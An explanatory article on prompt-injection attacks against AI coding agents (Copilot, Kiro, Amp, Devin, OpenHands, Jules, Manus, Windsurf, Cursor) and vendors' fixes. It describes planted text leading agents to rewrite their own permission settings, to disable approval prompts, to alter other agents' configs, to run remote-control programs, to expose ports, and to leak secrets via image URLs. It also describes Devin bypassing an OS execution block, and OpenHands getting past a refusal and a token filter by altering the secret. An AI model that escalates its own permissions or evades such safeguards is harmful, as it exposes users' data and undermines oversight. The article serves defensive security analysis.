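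Even a perfect argument check doesn't cover the processes that an approved command starts. Lecture slides from UT Austin on agent permissions explain that such rules govern only the agent's tool calls. For example, a command that runs a project's tests will run whatever code the tests contain. If the agent can edit the tests without asking, approving the test command in effect lets the agent run any program.

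### A sandbox with network limits

A sandbox avoids these problems because the operating system limits what a program can do while it runs, whatever its name and arguments. Trail of Bits ranks sandboxing first among the fixes, ahead of facades with proper argument handling, and treats drastically shorter lists of approved commands as the fallback. It calls lists of safe commands without a sandbox "fundamentally flawed".

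The sandbox that Anthropic added to Claude Code lets commands read files but write only inside the project, and it blocks the network by default. Anthropic describes these as boundaries set in advance to replace approval of each command. By the company's own account, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Some reduction would be expected, since commands that cannot do much damage no longer need approval.

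A sandbox makes extra work for the user when a task needs something outside its boundaries. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. For example, a developer whose tests contact a database on another machine has to allow that connection. A sandbox can also leave gaps. One that blocks connections to unknown sites but still passes on domain lookups would not have stopped the leaks from Claude Code and Amazon Q.

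Even when an agent runs in a sandbox, someone must decide which domains it may contact. Anthropic had a problem much like OpenAI's with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work. Cowork ran in an isolated virtual machine with a short list of permitted domains, including Anthropic's API, which it needed to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's other files to that account, and the network filter let them through because the API's address was permitted.

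Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain is better understood as a "capability grant", which lets the agent do anything a visitor can do there. It fixed Cowork by checking each request to its API and allowing only those that carry the token issued for the user's own session, which adds no prompts for the user. Anthropic could do this because it runs the API and knows which token to expect, whereas OpenAI has no comparable way to tell one customer's rented machine on azure.com from another's.

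## Agents that could change their own permission settings

Even a careful allowlist fails if the agent can rewrite it. Rehberger found that planted text could make Amp, GitHub Copilot and AWS Kiro edit the files that stored their permissions. All three normally asked before running an unfamiliar command, but none asked before writing a file, so an attacker could have the agent change its permissions and then run the command.

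Coding agents write files freely because that is most of their job, and one task may change dozens of files. Amp's *How We Think About Permissions* defends this practice by arguing that Git, which most developers use to record versions of their code, makes a wrong edit easy to undo. The argument works well for ordinary source code but poorly for a settings file, because the agent's software may act on a new setting as soon as the file is saved, and restoring the old file does not reverse a command that has already run. Git also records only the files in a project, and Amp kept its permissions outside the project.

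### From planted text to an unapproved command

The attack on Copilot needed two actions from the agent. The first was a small change to the project's settings file, requested in a comment that a stranger had put in a source file. VS Code, the editor in which Copilot runs, keeps the settings file in a folder beside the code. Copilot made the change without asking the user, because it treated the settings file like any other file, and it created the file if the project had none.

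One of the settings turns on auto-approval for every tool. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the change took effect immediately. The model then proposes the stranger's command, and the software runs it without an approval prompt.

Each part of the software worked as its developers intended. The editing tool edited a file, VS Code applied the changed setting, and Copilot stopped asking for approval, as the setting specified. The flaw came from the combination, because permission to write any file in the project included permission to write the settings file that controlled the approval prompts. A hijacked model could therefore turn off the prompts, which exist partly to catch hijacked models. Security engineers call this privilege escalation, meaning that a person or program gains more rights than it started with.

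Rehberger demonstrated the attack on Windows and macOS by using it to open the calculator. He also had Copilot download a program that connected the machine to his remote-control server. The auto-approval setting was experimental, but Microsoft shipped it in the standard version of VS Code, so he did not have to install a test version or opt in to anything.

An agent could also change its permissions without an attacker. Embrace the Red's Kiro post lists a model making a mistake or pursuing an assigned task among the possible causes. Rehberger expected that agents would eventually read their own documentation, learn which option to change and change it to finish a job. He gave no example of this, and all his demonstrations used planted text.

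### Three products compared

Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, kept its allowed commands and its list of MCP servers in the user-level VS Code settings file, which applies to every project. Rehberger noticed that Amp could write files outside the project folder without approval, so he could have it add commands to its allowlist or add an MCP server of his own. Embrace The Red reports that Amp immediately started the new server, which ran his test program.

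In the MCP route, writing the entry is enough to start the program. The agent never proposes a command, so rules about which commands need approval don't apply.

Rehberger's attack on Copilot changed only the project's settings file. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a separate attack on the user's own settings, which the news site The Stack attributes to the GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin. He put the injected prompt in a GitHub issue and asked Copilot about the issue. The agent altered the entry for an MCP server that he already used, VS Code reloaded the entry, and the calculator opened before he could respond. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the public record for Rehberger's flaw, rates its severity 7.8 out of 10 and lists Microsoft's larger Visual Studio product as affected, though Rehberger demonstrated the flaw in VS Code.

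Kiro, Amazon's coding editor, kept a list of the commands the user trusted in one project file and a list of MCP servers in another. Rehberger had the agent add an entry trusting all commands to the first file. When the agent saved a new entry in the second, his test program ran. The user only had to ask Kiro about the code, not compile or run it.

| | Amp | GitHub Copilot in VS Code | AWS Kiro |
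|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the settings | The user's own editor settings, outside the project | A file in the project; Stepankin also changed the user's own settings | Two files in the project |
| What the agent could change | Allowed commands; MCP servers | Auto-approval of every tool; MCP servers | Trusted commands, up to all of them; MCP servers |
| When the change took effect | Amp started a new MCP server at once | At once | Kiro started a new MCP server when it saved the file and ran newly trusted commands in the same demonstration |
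| Repair | An update from Sourcegraph, which Rehberger's post does not describe | Microsoft patched the flaw, blocked edits outside the project and later added approval prompts for sensitive files | Approval prompts, at first only in Supervised mode; later versions refuse such edits |

Rehberger advised AWS to move sensitive options such as the command allowlist out of the project and into the user's profile. Amp already kept its permissions there, but the agent could still change them. In his post on Amp, Rehberger wrote that storing settings in the user's private folder is typically a good approach because most agents can operate only within the project folder, but Amp could operate outside it. The advice to AWS therefore works only if the software prevents the agent from writing outside the project.

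Confining an agent's writes to the project folder would not have been enough by itself either, since the attacks on Kiro and Rehberger's attack on Copilot changed only project files. A vendor has to keep the settings outside the folders the agent can write to, or protect the settings file wherever it is. Stepankin's result supports this, since an agent that could write everywhere reached Copilot's settings both inside and outside the project.

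The speed of the change mattered as much as its location. VS Code listed each edited file and let the user choose "keep" or "undo", but it had already saved the edit. Stepankin pointed out that clicking "keep" therefore did nothing, and clicking "undo" would have been too late to stop the program. Reloading settings without a restart is convenient when only people edit them, but VS Code's developers now had to allow for edits by an agent that might be following an attacker's instructions.

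The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researcher Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 related flaws across AI coding editors by combining prompt injection with ordinary editor features.

### Other files that can run programs

When Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information about the Copilot flaw, he looked further and found other files in the project that the agent should not have been able to edit freely. One defines tasks, which are commands that VS Code can run for a project, such as its build command, and another lists MCP servers. He added that developers increasingly use several agents on the same code, and that those agents often keep their settings in the project folder too.

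Rehberger also had Copilot and Kiro turn the editor's colour scheme red, which does no damage but lets a viewer see that planted text has changed the settings.

Removing one dangerous option would therefore not have fixed the flaw. Kiro's current list of protected files suggests how many a vendor may have to consider. The list, in Kiro's *Privacy and security*, includes the VS Code settings folder, the files that define multi-folder projects, the MCP server list, Git's data folder, and the file that names what Kiro must not read. The Git folder belongs on the list because it can hold scripts that Git runs automatically.

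### Approval prompts for sensitive files

Rehberger's preferred fix was for a person to approve every edit before the software writes it, but Microsoft chose a narrower rule. Since the release described in Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent edits ordinary project files without asking but needs confirmation for system folders, files outside the project, and dotfiles (files whose names begin with a full stop, which by convention hold configuration).

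This rule barely inconveniences the user, since an agent seldom needs to change editor settings to repair a login test. In a later post, Rehberger suggested a similar rule, that vendors should at least require approval for dotfiles and dotfolders, and called it the "most practical approach currently".

The rule is weaker than full approval because an agent can edit a file that can start a program without a prompt if the file doesn't match the patterns. An overlooked option got past Claude Code's old list of forbidden arguments in much the same way. Users can also change the patterns, which are themselves a setting, so the patterns have to cover the file that stores them. Otherwise, an agent could remove the protection and then make an edit that would have needed approval.

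The prompt also works only if someone reads it. People may read a request to edit a settings file more carefully than the command prompts in Anthropic's experiment, because such requests are rarer, but the experiment did not test them.

Microsoft also changed the auto-approval setting. It found that users were turning it on without thinking hard about the consequences, and that some wrongly believed they needed it to auto-approve terminal commands. VS Code now shows a warning the first time the setting would take effect. Microsoft also renamed the setting and did not carry over old choices, so everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again.

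Auto-approval is still available. GitHub (2026) describes how users can turn it on for everything by typing a command into the chat, and recommends combining it with a sandbox for terminal commands. Microsoft's fixes leave users free to accept the risk of auto-approval but are meant to stop the agent from turning it on itself.

### Reviewing a change before the software saves it

Many editors show a proposed edit as a diff, which displays the lines to be removed and the lines that would replace them. Rehberger suggested that Copilot do the same. A diff protects the user only if the software waits for approval before writing the file, which VS Code did not do.

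Stepankin explained that VS Code saved edits automatically on purpose, because the agent makes small changes to several files step by step. An agent that has to stop before each save cannot run the tests on its new code, read the errors and try again. Amp argues that agents work best when they can get this kind of feedback.

The argument applies to source code but hardly at all to permissions. A vendor can let the agent save and test ordinary edits while holding back the few that change settings. For those files, a diff works as well as an approval prompt, and it also shows the user exactly which permission would change.

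### Permissions the agent cannot reach

Storing permissions outside the project also protects against settings files that a stranger added before the developer downloaded the project. According to Amp's *Configuration*, the current version reads settings from both the project and the user's profile but ignores certain security settings in the project, including the one that allows everything and the one that lists trusted MCP servers. Amp's reason is that "anyone who can change a repository could otherwise choose them for you". A project's settings can still list MCP servers, but Amp requires the user's explicit approval before they run.

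These rules prevent the project folder from being a source of permissions, but Rehberger exploited Amp by changing the user's own settings file. Amp's *Security Reference* lists the company's current defences against prompt injection, including up-to-date models, a web search provider with its own protections, automatic removal of secrets and a record of every tool call. It lists no rule that keeps the agent away from the settings file.

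Amp has also left more decisions about permissions to its customers. In the rebuilt product, permissions are part of the plugin interface, and Amp tells organisations that need a policy to build one, with the agent's help if they like. Amp's *Permissions Reference* covers the older rules, which now run as a plugin. By default, they allow edits to project files, though users can add rules, such as the reference's example that blocks edits to dotfiles. A team that wants the protection VS Code applies by default may therefore have to set it up.

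Kiro has gone further. Version 1.0 replaced the list of trusted commands, and Kiro's *Capability-based permissions* places the new rules in the user's profile even when they apply to only one project. Kiro's *Permissions* adds that the agent can never write to the folders that hold these rules. No rule or preset can lift this restriction, not even the preset that allows every other kind of action. A user can still grant a lasting permission by choosing "Always allow" at an approval prompt, and Kiro then saves the rule without involving the model.

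This combination addresses the weaknesses of all three 2025 products. The permissions are stored outside the project, where a stranger's files cannot supply them and the agent cannot reach them. A flat refusal also does not depend on the user paying attention. The main drawback is that the agent cannot help with legitimate changes to its permissions, which the user has to make by hand or through a prompt.

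Blocking edits through the file tool does not by itself stop an agent from writing files with shell commands. Amp's developers have noticed that an agent denied one tool looks for another, for example by running a command to read a file it cannot open. When Kiro's local command sandbox is active, its rules on file writes also limit what shell commands can change. Without the sandbox, protection depends on the user's command permissions, which are weaker if the user has trusted a broad group of commands.

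### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what an agent can do even if the agent changes its own settings. GitHub recommends running Copilot in a container or in Codespaces, its service for renting cloud development machines. The agent's tools then run inside that environment, so an unapproved command cannot reach the rest of the developer's computer.

The sandbox also needs protection from the agent, because an agent that could edit the file containing the sandbox's limits could again loosen its own restrictions. Kiro blocks all writes to the folder where it keeps its sandbox's state. In Amazon's managed cloud sandbox, however, a user who trusts the project can remove the prompts for VS Code settings and Git's folder. Amazon can be more lenient there because the commands run on a machine set aside for the task.

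VS Code can also open an unfamiliar project in a restricted mode, which prevents tasks from running automatically and turns off Copilot's chat. This is safe but disables the agent, so it suits a project the developer only wants to read.

### What Kiro's first repair covered

Kiro had two modes. In Autopilot, the agent's file changes took effect immediately, and the user could review or reverse them later. In Supervised mode, the user reviewed changes before the agent continued. AWS acknowledged that the flaw existed in both modes and said that version 0.1.42 required confirmation for changes to the settings files "when configured in Supervised mode". Its bulletin lists 0.1.42 as both the affected and the fixed version, which is probably a mistake.

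The flaw existed even in Kiro's Supervised mode, in which users review the agent's changes. According to Kiro's documentation from August 2026, the software writes each change to disk as the agent makes it, asks the user to accept or reject the changes at the end of the agent's turn, and restores the old files if the user rejects them. If the 2025 version worked this way, a new permission would have been active before the user saw it, so to fix the flaw, Kiro had to ask for approval before the write.

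AWS says the fix did not change Autopilot, which Kiro's documentation lists as the default mode. Autopilot let the agent change files without review but still required approval for commands the user had not trusted. If the agent could add to the list of trusted commands without asking, that requirement gave little protection against text planted by an attacker. AWS could argue that Autopilot users accepted this risk when they agreed to unreviewed file changes. Rehberger's post reports the flaws as fixed in version 0.1.42 and mentions no difference between the modes.

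AWS later closed this gap. By August 2026, Kiro asked for approval in both modes before the agent wrote to a protected file. The current version, which calls Autopilot "Accept file changes", also blocks edits to the permission files. In that mode, Kiro still creates, edits and deletes ordinary files without asking, but it asks before it runs commands.

### Agents that change one another's settings

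As vendors began to protect their own settings files, Rehberger pointed out that an agent could still edit another vendor's. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* describes a developer who uses both Copilot and Claude Code on one project, perhaps to have one review the other's work. An attacker uses planted text to take control of Copilot and make it add an MCP server to Claude Code's settings. When the developer next opens Claude Code, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's program. Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's settings.

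Each vendor's rule covers only its own agent's files, so neither rule prevents one agent from changing another's settings. Copilot treated Claude Code's settings as ordinary project files, and Claude Code treated the changed settings as the developer's choices. This attack is slower than the original attack because nothing happens until the developer uses the second agent, and it works only on people who use both agents in the same project. Rehberger demonstrated it in a video but did not measure how often it succeeds.

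Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, wrote that well-designed agents had by then locked down their own settings, but that running several agents together reintroduced the vulnerability. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, independently found the same technique in March 2026 and reported that it still worked despite improvements in agents' self-protection.

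Rehberger advised vendors to isolate each agent's configuration from the others and to have agents propose changes before writing them. VS Code's approval prompt for dotfiles partly does this, because most of the settings files he named are dotfiles or are in folders whose names start with a dot. A release two weeks before Willison's comment included the prompt, and Rehberger does not state which version he tested.

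The prompt does not cover every file that agents share. Many agents read project instruction files, and some of these have ordinary names. The same VS Code release began to load one such file automatically so that teams could give several agents the same guidance. Text that a hijacked agent writes there cannot grant permissions, but the next agent may treat it as the developer's instructions.

The second agent can also check settings before it acts on them, whoever wrote them. In interactive sessions, Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder the first time they start it there, and Anthropic describes a separate approval prompt for MCP servers that a project's file supplies. Kiro ignores a project's MCP servers until the user trusts the project, and stores that decision outside the project. VS Code used to offer MCP servers that the user had installed in other applications, such as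 Claude Code, but Microsoft turned this off by default in the September release.

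## Agents that acted without any approval step

Devin, OpenHands and Manus carried out the actions in Rehberger's demonstrations without asking for approval, and Google's Jules asked only once, at the start of a session. Copilot, Kiro and Amp normally asked before running an unfamiliar command, so an attacker had to change their settings first.

Vendors of cloud agents deliberately leave out approval prompts because they expect the user to leave while the agent works, and they rely on the sandbox to contain any damage. Google tells Jules users in its *FAQ* that they can submit a task, "go do something else" and return when it is done. Each task runs in a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud that holds a copy of the project. When Google opened Jules to the public, Korevec (2025) promised users in *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* that their data "stays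 isolated within the execution environment".

A separate machine protects well against accidents, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder there deletes only a copy. How well the machine protects against theft depends on what the user or the vendor has put on it and whether data can get out, because a copied key works as well as the original.

### Devin

Devin is a cloud agent that Cognition sells as an AI software engineer. Rehberger tested it in April 2025 and paid $500 for 30 days' access, though Cognition later offered a cheaper plan.

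*I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes what happened when he asked Devin to investigate a GitHub issue he had prepared. The issue mentioned a support tool and linked to his website. Devin followed the link, downloaded a program and tried to run it. The operating system blocked it because the file lacked permission to run. Devin opened another terminal, gave the file that permission and ran it. The program then connected the machine to Rehberger's remote-control server.

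The operating system's refusal was an ordinary precaution that might have made a person stop and think. Coding agents treat an error as a problem to solve, which is useful when a test fails but harmful when the error is protecting the machine. In early attempts, Devin stopped the downloaded program soon after starting it, but this gave little protection. Rehberger showed that an attacker could steal secrets within a few milliseconds of the connection.

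Devin's machine often held secrets such as API keys and passwords, which users can save for the agent in Cognition's built-in store. According to *Session-Specific Secrets*, an older page of Devin's documentation, a developer's application could read a stored secret like any other environment variable. This was convenient because most software expects to find its keys there, but it also let a command planted by a stranger read them.

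Devin also had unrestricted internet access by default. In Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, Rehberger extracted secrets through a terminal command, Devin's web browser and an image displayed in the chat. In the terminal test, Devin made several mistakes in the request meant to send the data and corrected them until the data arrived. In another test, it pasted access tokens for Slack and Jira, a project-tracking service, into an outside website. All of this followed from a request to investigate a GitHub issue.

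Rehberger tried and failed to leak data through Slack's link previews. Chat programs often fetch a linked page to show a preview, which can send out data contained in the link before anyone clicks. Cognition had apparently turned previews off for Devin's Slack messages, and nothing leaked until Rehberger clicked the link himself.

The last of the three posts covers a tool Rehberger found in Devin's system prompt. Programs accept network connections through numbered entry points called ports, and a website under development usually accepts them only from the machine it runs on. Devin's tool gives a port a public web address so that users can try out sites the agent has built. Devin could use the tool without approval. In the demonstration, a web page caused Devin to start a server that offered the machine's files, publish the server's port and send Rehberger the new address. He could then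 open the files from anywhere on the internet. Embrace The Red reports no other protection, such as a firewall rule restricting who could connect.

According to Rehberger's slides, Devin often refused the port request in one form but consistently followed it in another. He does not report how many attempts he made, so the success rate is unknown.

Rehberger contrasted two ways of building coding agents. Some companies start with a few core functions and a person who approves actions, then add capabilities slowly. His example was Claude Code. Others give the agent access to everything and "hope for the best". The comparison is a little unfair to Cognition, since a Claude Code user was typically at the keyboard, while a Devin user might have sent the task from Slack and moved on. But an agent that works without supervision needs stricter limits on its machine, and Devin's defaults in April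 2025 were looser.

### OpenHands

In Rehberger's test of OpenHands, originally called OpenDevin, the user asked the agent only to load a web page. The page contained instructions to download and start a program, and the agent followed them, which gave Rehberger remote control. He had used the same instructions in October 2024 against Anthropic's computer-use agent, which operates a computer through its screen. For OpenHands he changed only the program to download.

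Rehberger also tried ClickFix, a technique that criminals use against people. A web page claims that something is broken or that visitors must prove they are human, then persuades them to paste a command into a terminal. His slides name five hacking groups that use it. Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* applies it to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reports that nearly all the variations he built worked. When he showed such a page to OpenHands, the agent copied the command and pasted it into its terminal tool on the first try.

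A person may find it odd when a website tells them to open a terminal. Coding agents open terminals all the time, because ordinary installation pages also list commands to copy and run, and a model has to tell a malicious page from a legitimate one by the text alone. Later tests of Claude suggest that newer models are better at this than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was, but the version of OpenHands that Rehberger described had no safer setting for users to choose. He proposed a feature that asks the user before the agent runs terminal commands or browses to other sites.

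### Jules

Jules had a tool that could run any operating-system command, and its machine could connect to any address on the internet. Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent* describes a GitHub issue with planted text that led Jules to download and start a remote-control program.

Unlike Devin, Jules had an approval step. It proposed a plan at the start of a session, and the user could object. If the user did not respond, Jules approved the plan itself, at first after 20 seconds and later after 120. When the user added another task to the same conversation, Jules carried it out without proposing a new plan.

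Google's advice to users makes the timer a weak protection. The FAQ says they can leave after submitting a task, and suggests turning on notifications to hear when a plan is ready. A user who followed this advice had 120 seconds to notice the message, return, and find the harmful step in the plan. Having Jules pause until the user answered would help more than a longer timer. Pausing would cause some delay, but automatic approval let an attacker rely on the user's absence.

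The FAQ also tells users not to keep API keys in their repositories and makes them responsible for the code they run. Rehberger gave stricter advice, recommending that people keep Jules away from important private code and the credentials of live systems, at least for the time being. This mostly leaves public projects, where an attacker has less to steal but strangers can most easily write an issue.

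### Manus

Manus's cloud machine included a VS Code server, which lets a person edit files through a web browser. A password protected the server, and its port was not open to the internet.

Rehberger asked Manus to summarise a PDF in which he had planted instructions. Manus, like Devin, had a tool for exposing ports to the internet, and it used the tool on the VS Code server without asking. It then read the password from a configuration file on the same machine and sent the password and the new public address to Rehberger by visiting his website. He logged in and had full control of the machine, including any documents and secrets on it.

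The password would have kept out a stranger who found the address, but not someone who controlled the agent, because the agent could read the file containing the password. Embrace the Red calls restricting a published port to known network addresses the "most obvious practical defense". The user could still open the site from an approved address, while an attacker connecting from elsewhere would be blocked even with the web address and password.

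### Windsurf and its connected tools

Windsurf runs on the developer's own computer, where someone is usually present to approve an action. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration* reports that once a user had added an MCP server, Windsurf ran all of that server's tools without approval. It had no setting that required approval before a tool call.

For the demonstration, Rehberger installed the Slack server from Windsurf's store. The user asked only about the code, but a comment in a source file led the agent to fetch a message from a private Slack channel and post it in a public one. A sandbox around Windsurf would not have prevented this, because the agent used Slack access that the user had given it, without running any program or touching files it should have left alone.

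Users could protect themselves by turning off individual tools. If they let the agent read Slack but disabled posting, planted text could not make it post through that server. But they could not have the agent draft messages and send them only after approving them. Rehberger wanted users to be able to let each tool run automatically, approve each use, or disable it. He noted that most other vendors already offered settings for each tool.

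He had mixed feelings about his proposal because he thinks frequent prompts train people to click through them, a habit he has called the "Normalization of Deviance" in AI. He still considered approval the best protection available for consequential actions such as deleting a file or sending an email. His proposal is easier to defend if users require approval for only a few tools.

### What the sandbox protects

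Running an agent on a remote machine keeps an attacker away from the developer's laptop. Because Jules also uses a new machine for each task, an intruder probably loses access when the task ends, unless they have stolen keys that work on other systems.

The sandbox does not protect whatever the agent needs for its work, including its access to the repository and the source code, which is among many software companies' most valuable property. An agent that can push branches and open pull requests can propose an attacker's code to the rest of the team, and that code runs outside the sandbox when a colleague accepts and runs it.

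Tokens for other services also pose a risk because the attacker can use them from any computer. The risk is even greater if the machine is connected to the company's private network. An intruder could then use it to reach other machines, a danger Rehberger called lateral movement. He said Cognition should tell customers openly not to connect Devin to such a network.

Part of the product may also run outside the sandbox. OpenHands can work in a container on the user's computer, but its chat window is in the user's browser. When the agent's reply contains an image, the browser requests it from the address in the reply, and the request can carry data. The container does not stop this because the browser sends the request.

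Rehberger suggested that companies treat an agent as a potential malicious insider. Companies already know how to limit the harm a dishonest employee can do, by restricting each person's access and recording their actions. He added that agents could act faster and in greater numbers. When an agent runs on a vendor's machine, though, the customer's security team may not be able to see what it does. Rehberger noted that Devin's machines lacked the monitoring software that companies normally install on their own computers.

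According to GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*, prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent has access to sensitive systems, is exposed to untrusted content, and acts without human approval. Cloud agents act without approval by design, and an agent that handles bug reports from the public can hardly avoid untrusted content. The remaining options are to reduce what the agent can reach, restrict where its data can go, and restore approval for a few actions.

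### Limiting outgoing connections

Rehberger recommended that Devin and Jules block outgoing connections by default, following the example of the web version of Codex. This would have interfered with every cloud demonstration described here. The remote-control programs could not have connected to his server, and even the published ports were useful to him only after he received their addresses.

Devin's customers can now set such limits. Cognition's *Security Profiles* describes sets of restrictions that an administrator can apply to a whole organisation or a single session. One restriction is a list of permitted destinations, which covers the browser, software downloads and terminal commands. If Devin needs a site that is not on the list, it asks for access, and the connection stays blocked until someone approves it. An administrator can make a profile mandatory so that nobody at a lower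 level can loosen it. Sessions that Devin itself starts have the same restrictions, so a hijacked agent cannot escape them by handing its work to another agent.

A security profile restricts only what the administrator has configured, and a session without one runs unrestricted. By contrast, Anthropic starts Claude Code's cloud sessions with a default list of permitted domains, which users can extend. The default matters most for small teams, which are unlikely to have an administrator who writes security profiles.

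A network list also does not cover everything. The azure.com entry in Codex's list let an attacker in through a domain that looked trustworthy. In Devin, the administrator controls MCP servers separately, and a permitted server stays reachable whatever the network list contains, so the list would not have stopped an attack on Devin like the Slack attack on Windsurf. When a company runs Devin sessions on its own machines, Cognition publishes the list but does not enforce it, so the company has no network limit unless it sets up its own firewall.

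The chat window needs its own control, for the same reason as with OpenHands. In November 2026, Cognition added an option to Devin's security profiles that blocks images from other sites until the user clicks on them, according to the Devin release notes, *2026* (2026).

### Secrets with less reach

According to Cognition's current documentation, *Giving Devin Credentials*, Devin also no longer places stored secrets in every terminal session and instead supplies each one only to the commands and tools that need it. A planted command that lists the environment variables should therefore expose much less. Cognition does not link the change to Rehberger's reports.

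The weakness is that Devin helps decide which commands get which secrets. If a script needs a key, the user tells Devin, and Devin attaches the key to the relevant commands. Planted text that takes control of the model could influence that decision too. Cognition offers a setting that requires a person to approve each use of a secret, but it is off by default.

Tying a secret to one repository limits what a successful attack can steal, because Devin has that secret only when it works there. An organisation-wide secret is available in every future Devin session, including those that read issues from strangers. Cognition also recommends giving Devin its own account on each service. Someone who steals its credentials then gets only that account's permissions, which can be much narrower than an employee's, and the company can close the account without locking out any employees.

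Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen key. A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. It protects less against an attacker who is ready to use it, because Rehberger's program could collect secrets almost at once. Since October 2026, some MCP servers in Devin can obtain a fresh token before each call, so the user does not have to store a permanent one for them.

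### Approval for a few actions

An unattended agent can still ask for permission if it asks rarely and waits for the answer. Publishing a port is a good time to ask, because the agent does it so that a person can look at a website, and that person can probably approve the request. Asking is impractical for reading files or running tests, which the agent does constantly.

Many of the flaws were still open in mid-August 2025. Willison thought most of them were unfixed because a fix would make the tool much less useful, and he concluded that some products were "simply insecure as designed". This explanation fits Devin's ability to run any command and visit any site, which is much of what customers pay for. It fits the port tools poorly, because restricting a published port to known addresses, or asking the user before publishing it, would inconvenience users very little.

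Devin has since gained more controls of this sort. According to the release notes for 12 November 2026, an organisation can now set each MCP tool to be allowed, blocked or subject to approval, the same three choices Rehberger had wanted in Windsurf. Users who assign tasks from a chat program also receive approval requests, and on 9 November Cognition added a "Deny" button beside "Approve" on the permission cards that Devin posts in Slack.

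Another November change merges several requests of the same kind into one card. This reduces interruptions, but it may also lead people to approve a dangerous request along with harmless ones. The developers in Anthropic's approval experiment were working through a session when the dangerous request appeared. Someone reading a card on a phone between meetings knows less about what the agent has been doing, and may judge the request less accurately.

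## How secrets left the machine through images, links and stored memories

An approval prompt can stop only operations that the software classifies as actions. Showing an image in a chat reply requires fetching it from a web server, and many coding agents did this without asking for approval. Rehberger used these image requests to extract data from seven of the twelve coding agents in the series, including Devin.

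*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named the underlying problem in June, two months before the series. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Planted text can lead an agent with all three to steal the data, and removing any one prevents the theft. Willison notes that his idea inspired Rehberger's "AI kill chain", which ends with automatic tool invocation. The trifecta's third condition covers more kinds of theft, because data can also leave without a tool call.

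Secrets can leak without a connection to the attacker's server. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, summarises a scenario in which a developer connects Cursor to a customer-support database hosted by Supabase. Planted text in a customer's message leads the agent to copy private access tokens into the same support thread, where the customer can read them. Supabase's documentation recommends read-only access, which prevents this leak because the agent can no longer write to the thread.

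Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove. A coding agent needs the developer's files, and it can hardly avoid text written by strangers. When the security firm Zenity Labs showed that a planted support ticket could lead Cursor to send out a key, Cursor advised users to connect only to trusted content. Willison considered this advice difficult to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text to the model.

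### How an image's address carries data

Chat windows usually display replies written in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. To include a picture, the model writes its web address, and the window fetches the picture when it displays the reply. An address can end with extra text for the server to read, such as the search terms in a search site's address. An attacker plants instructions telling the model to write the address of an image on the attacker's server, with private data at the end. When the window requests the image, the server logs the full address, including the private data. A name lookup can leak data in much the same way, but a web address has room for far more.

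The model only writes text here, and the chat window makes the connection. The agent's software shows no approval prompt because there is no tool call to check. Security researchers call this a zero-click leak because the user does nothing after the original request.

According to Willison (2023), Roman Samoilenko described the technique against ChatGPT in April 2023, using a single-pixel image. By June 2024, Willison (2024) had recorded the same flaw in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q, NotebookLM and GitHub Copilot Chat. The coding agents of 2025 therefore had a flaw that other vendors had already fixed in their own products.

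### Six coding agents

The table leaves out Devin, which leaked data through a terminal, a browser and images. The table's last column gives the status when Rehberger published, except for Cursor.

| Product | Way out | Data taken in the demonstrations | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Image inside a diagram | An API key; stored memories | Version 1.3; version 1.7 closed remaining gaps |
| Amp | Image in the chat | Earlier conversation; the secrets file | Fixed |
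| OpenHands | Image in the chat | A GitHub access token | None |
| Cline | Image in the chat | The secrets file | None |
| Jules | Image in the chat; web-page tool | Earlier conversation; a source file | Incomplete, as far as Rehberger could tell |
| Windsurf | Image in the chat; web-page tool | The secrets file; details of later conversations | None |

Cursor leaked data through Mermaid, a notation for writing diagrams as text. Rehberger asked Cursor for a diagram with an image from another website in one of its boxes, and Cursor fetched the image. According to Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, he then used a comment in a source file to make the agent search a project for API keys and put one in the address of such an image. He also took the memories Cursor had stored about the developer. The diagram appears all at once, so the user can't see the data on the screen as it leaves, even when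 there is a lot of it.

Cursor's first fix was incomplete. CVELogic's *Cursor* describes a second vulnerability, CVE-2025-61589, in versions up to 1.6, and mentions ways to bypass the first fix. According to SentinelOne, version 1.7 fixed the second vulnerability. Limiting the window's network requests covers every image notation, including any that a vendor could easily miss when blocking them one at a time.

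MITRE's official record of the first flaw, *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025), rates its severity at only 4.4 out of 10. The rating is based on the attack being complex and requiring the attacker to already have high privileges. The privilege requirement seems inconsistent with Rehberger's demonstration, in which the attacker needed only to get a comment into a file.

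To attack Amp, Rehberger reused a web page he had written long before for another demonstration, and it worked unchanged. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* describes how the page told the agent to "backup" the conversation by displaying an image. In a second test, a comment in a source file led Amp to search the secrets file first, so the attacker could also take data the user had never brought into the chat.

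In OpenHands, the model refused Rehberger's first requests for the GitHub token, and the software hid the token if it appeared in a reply. Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* reports that he got past both defences. The software recognised the token only in its original form, so an altered copy went through. Filters that search for known secrets generally have this weakness, because a model can rewrite a secret in many ways and the attacker can reverse the change.

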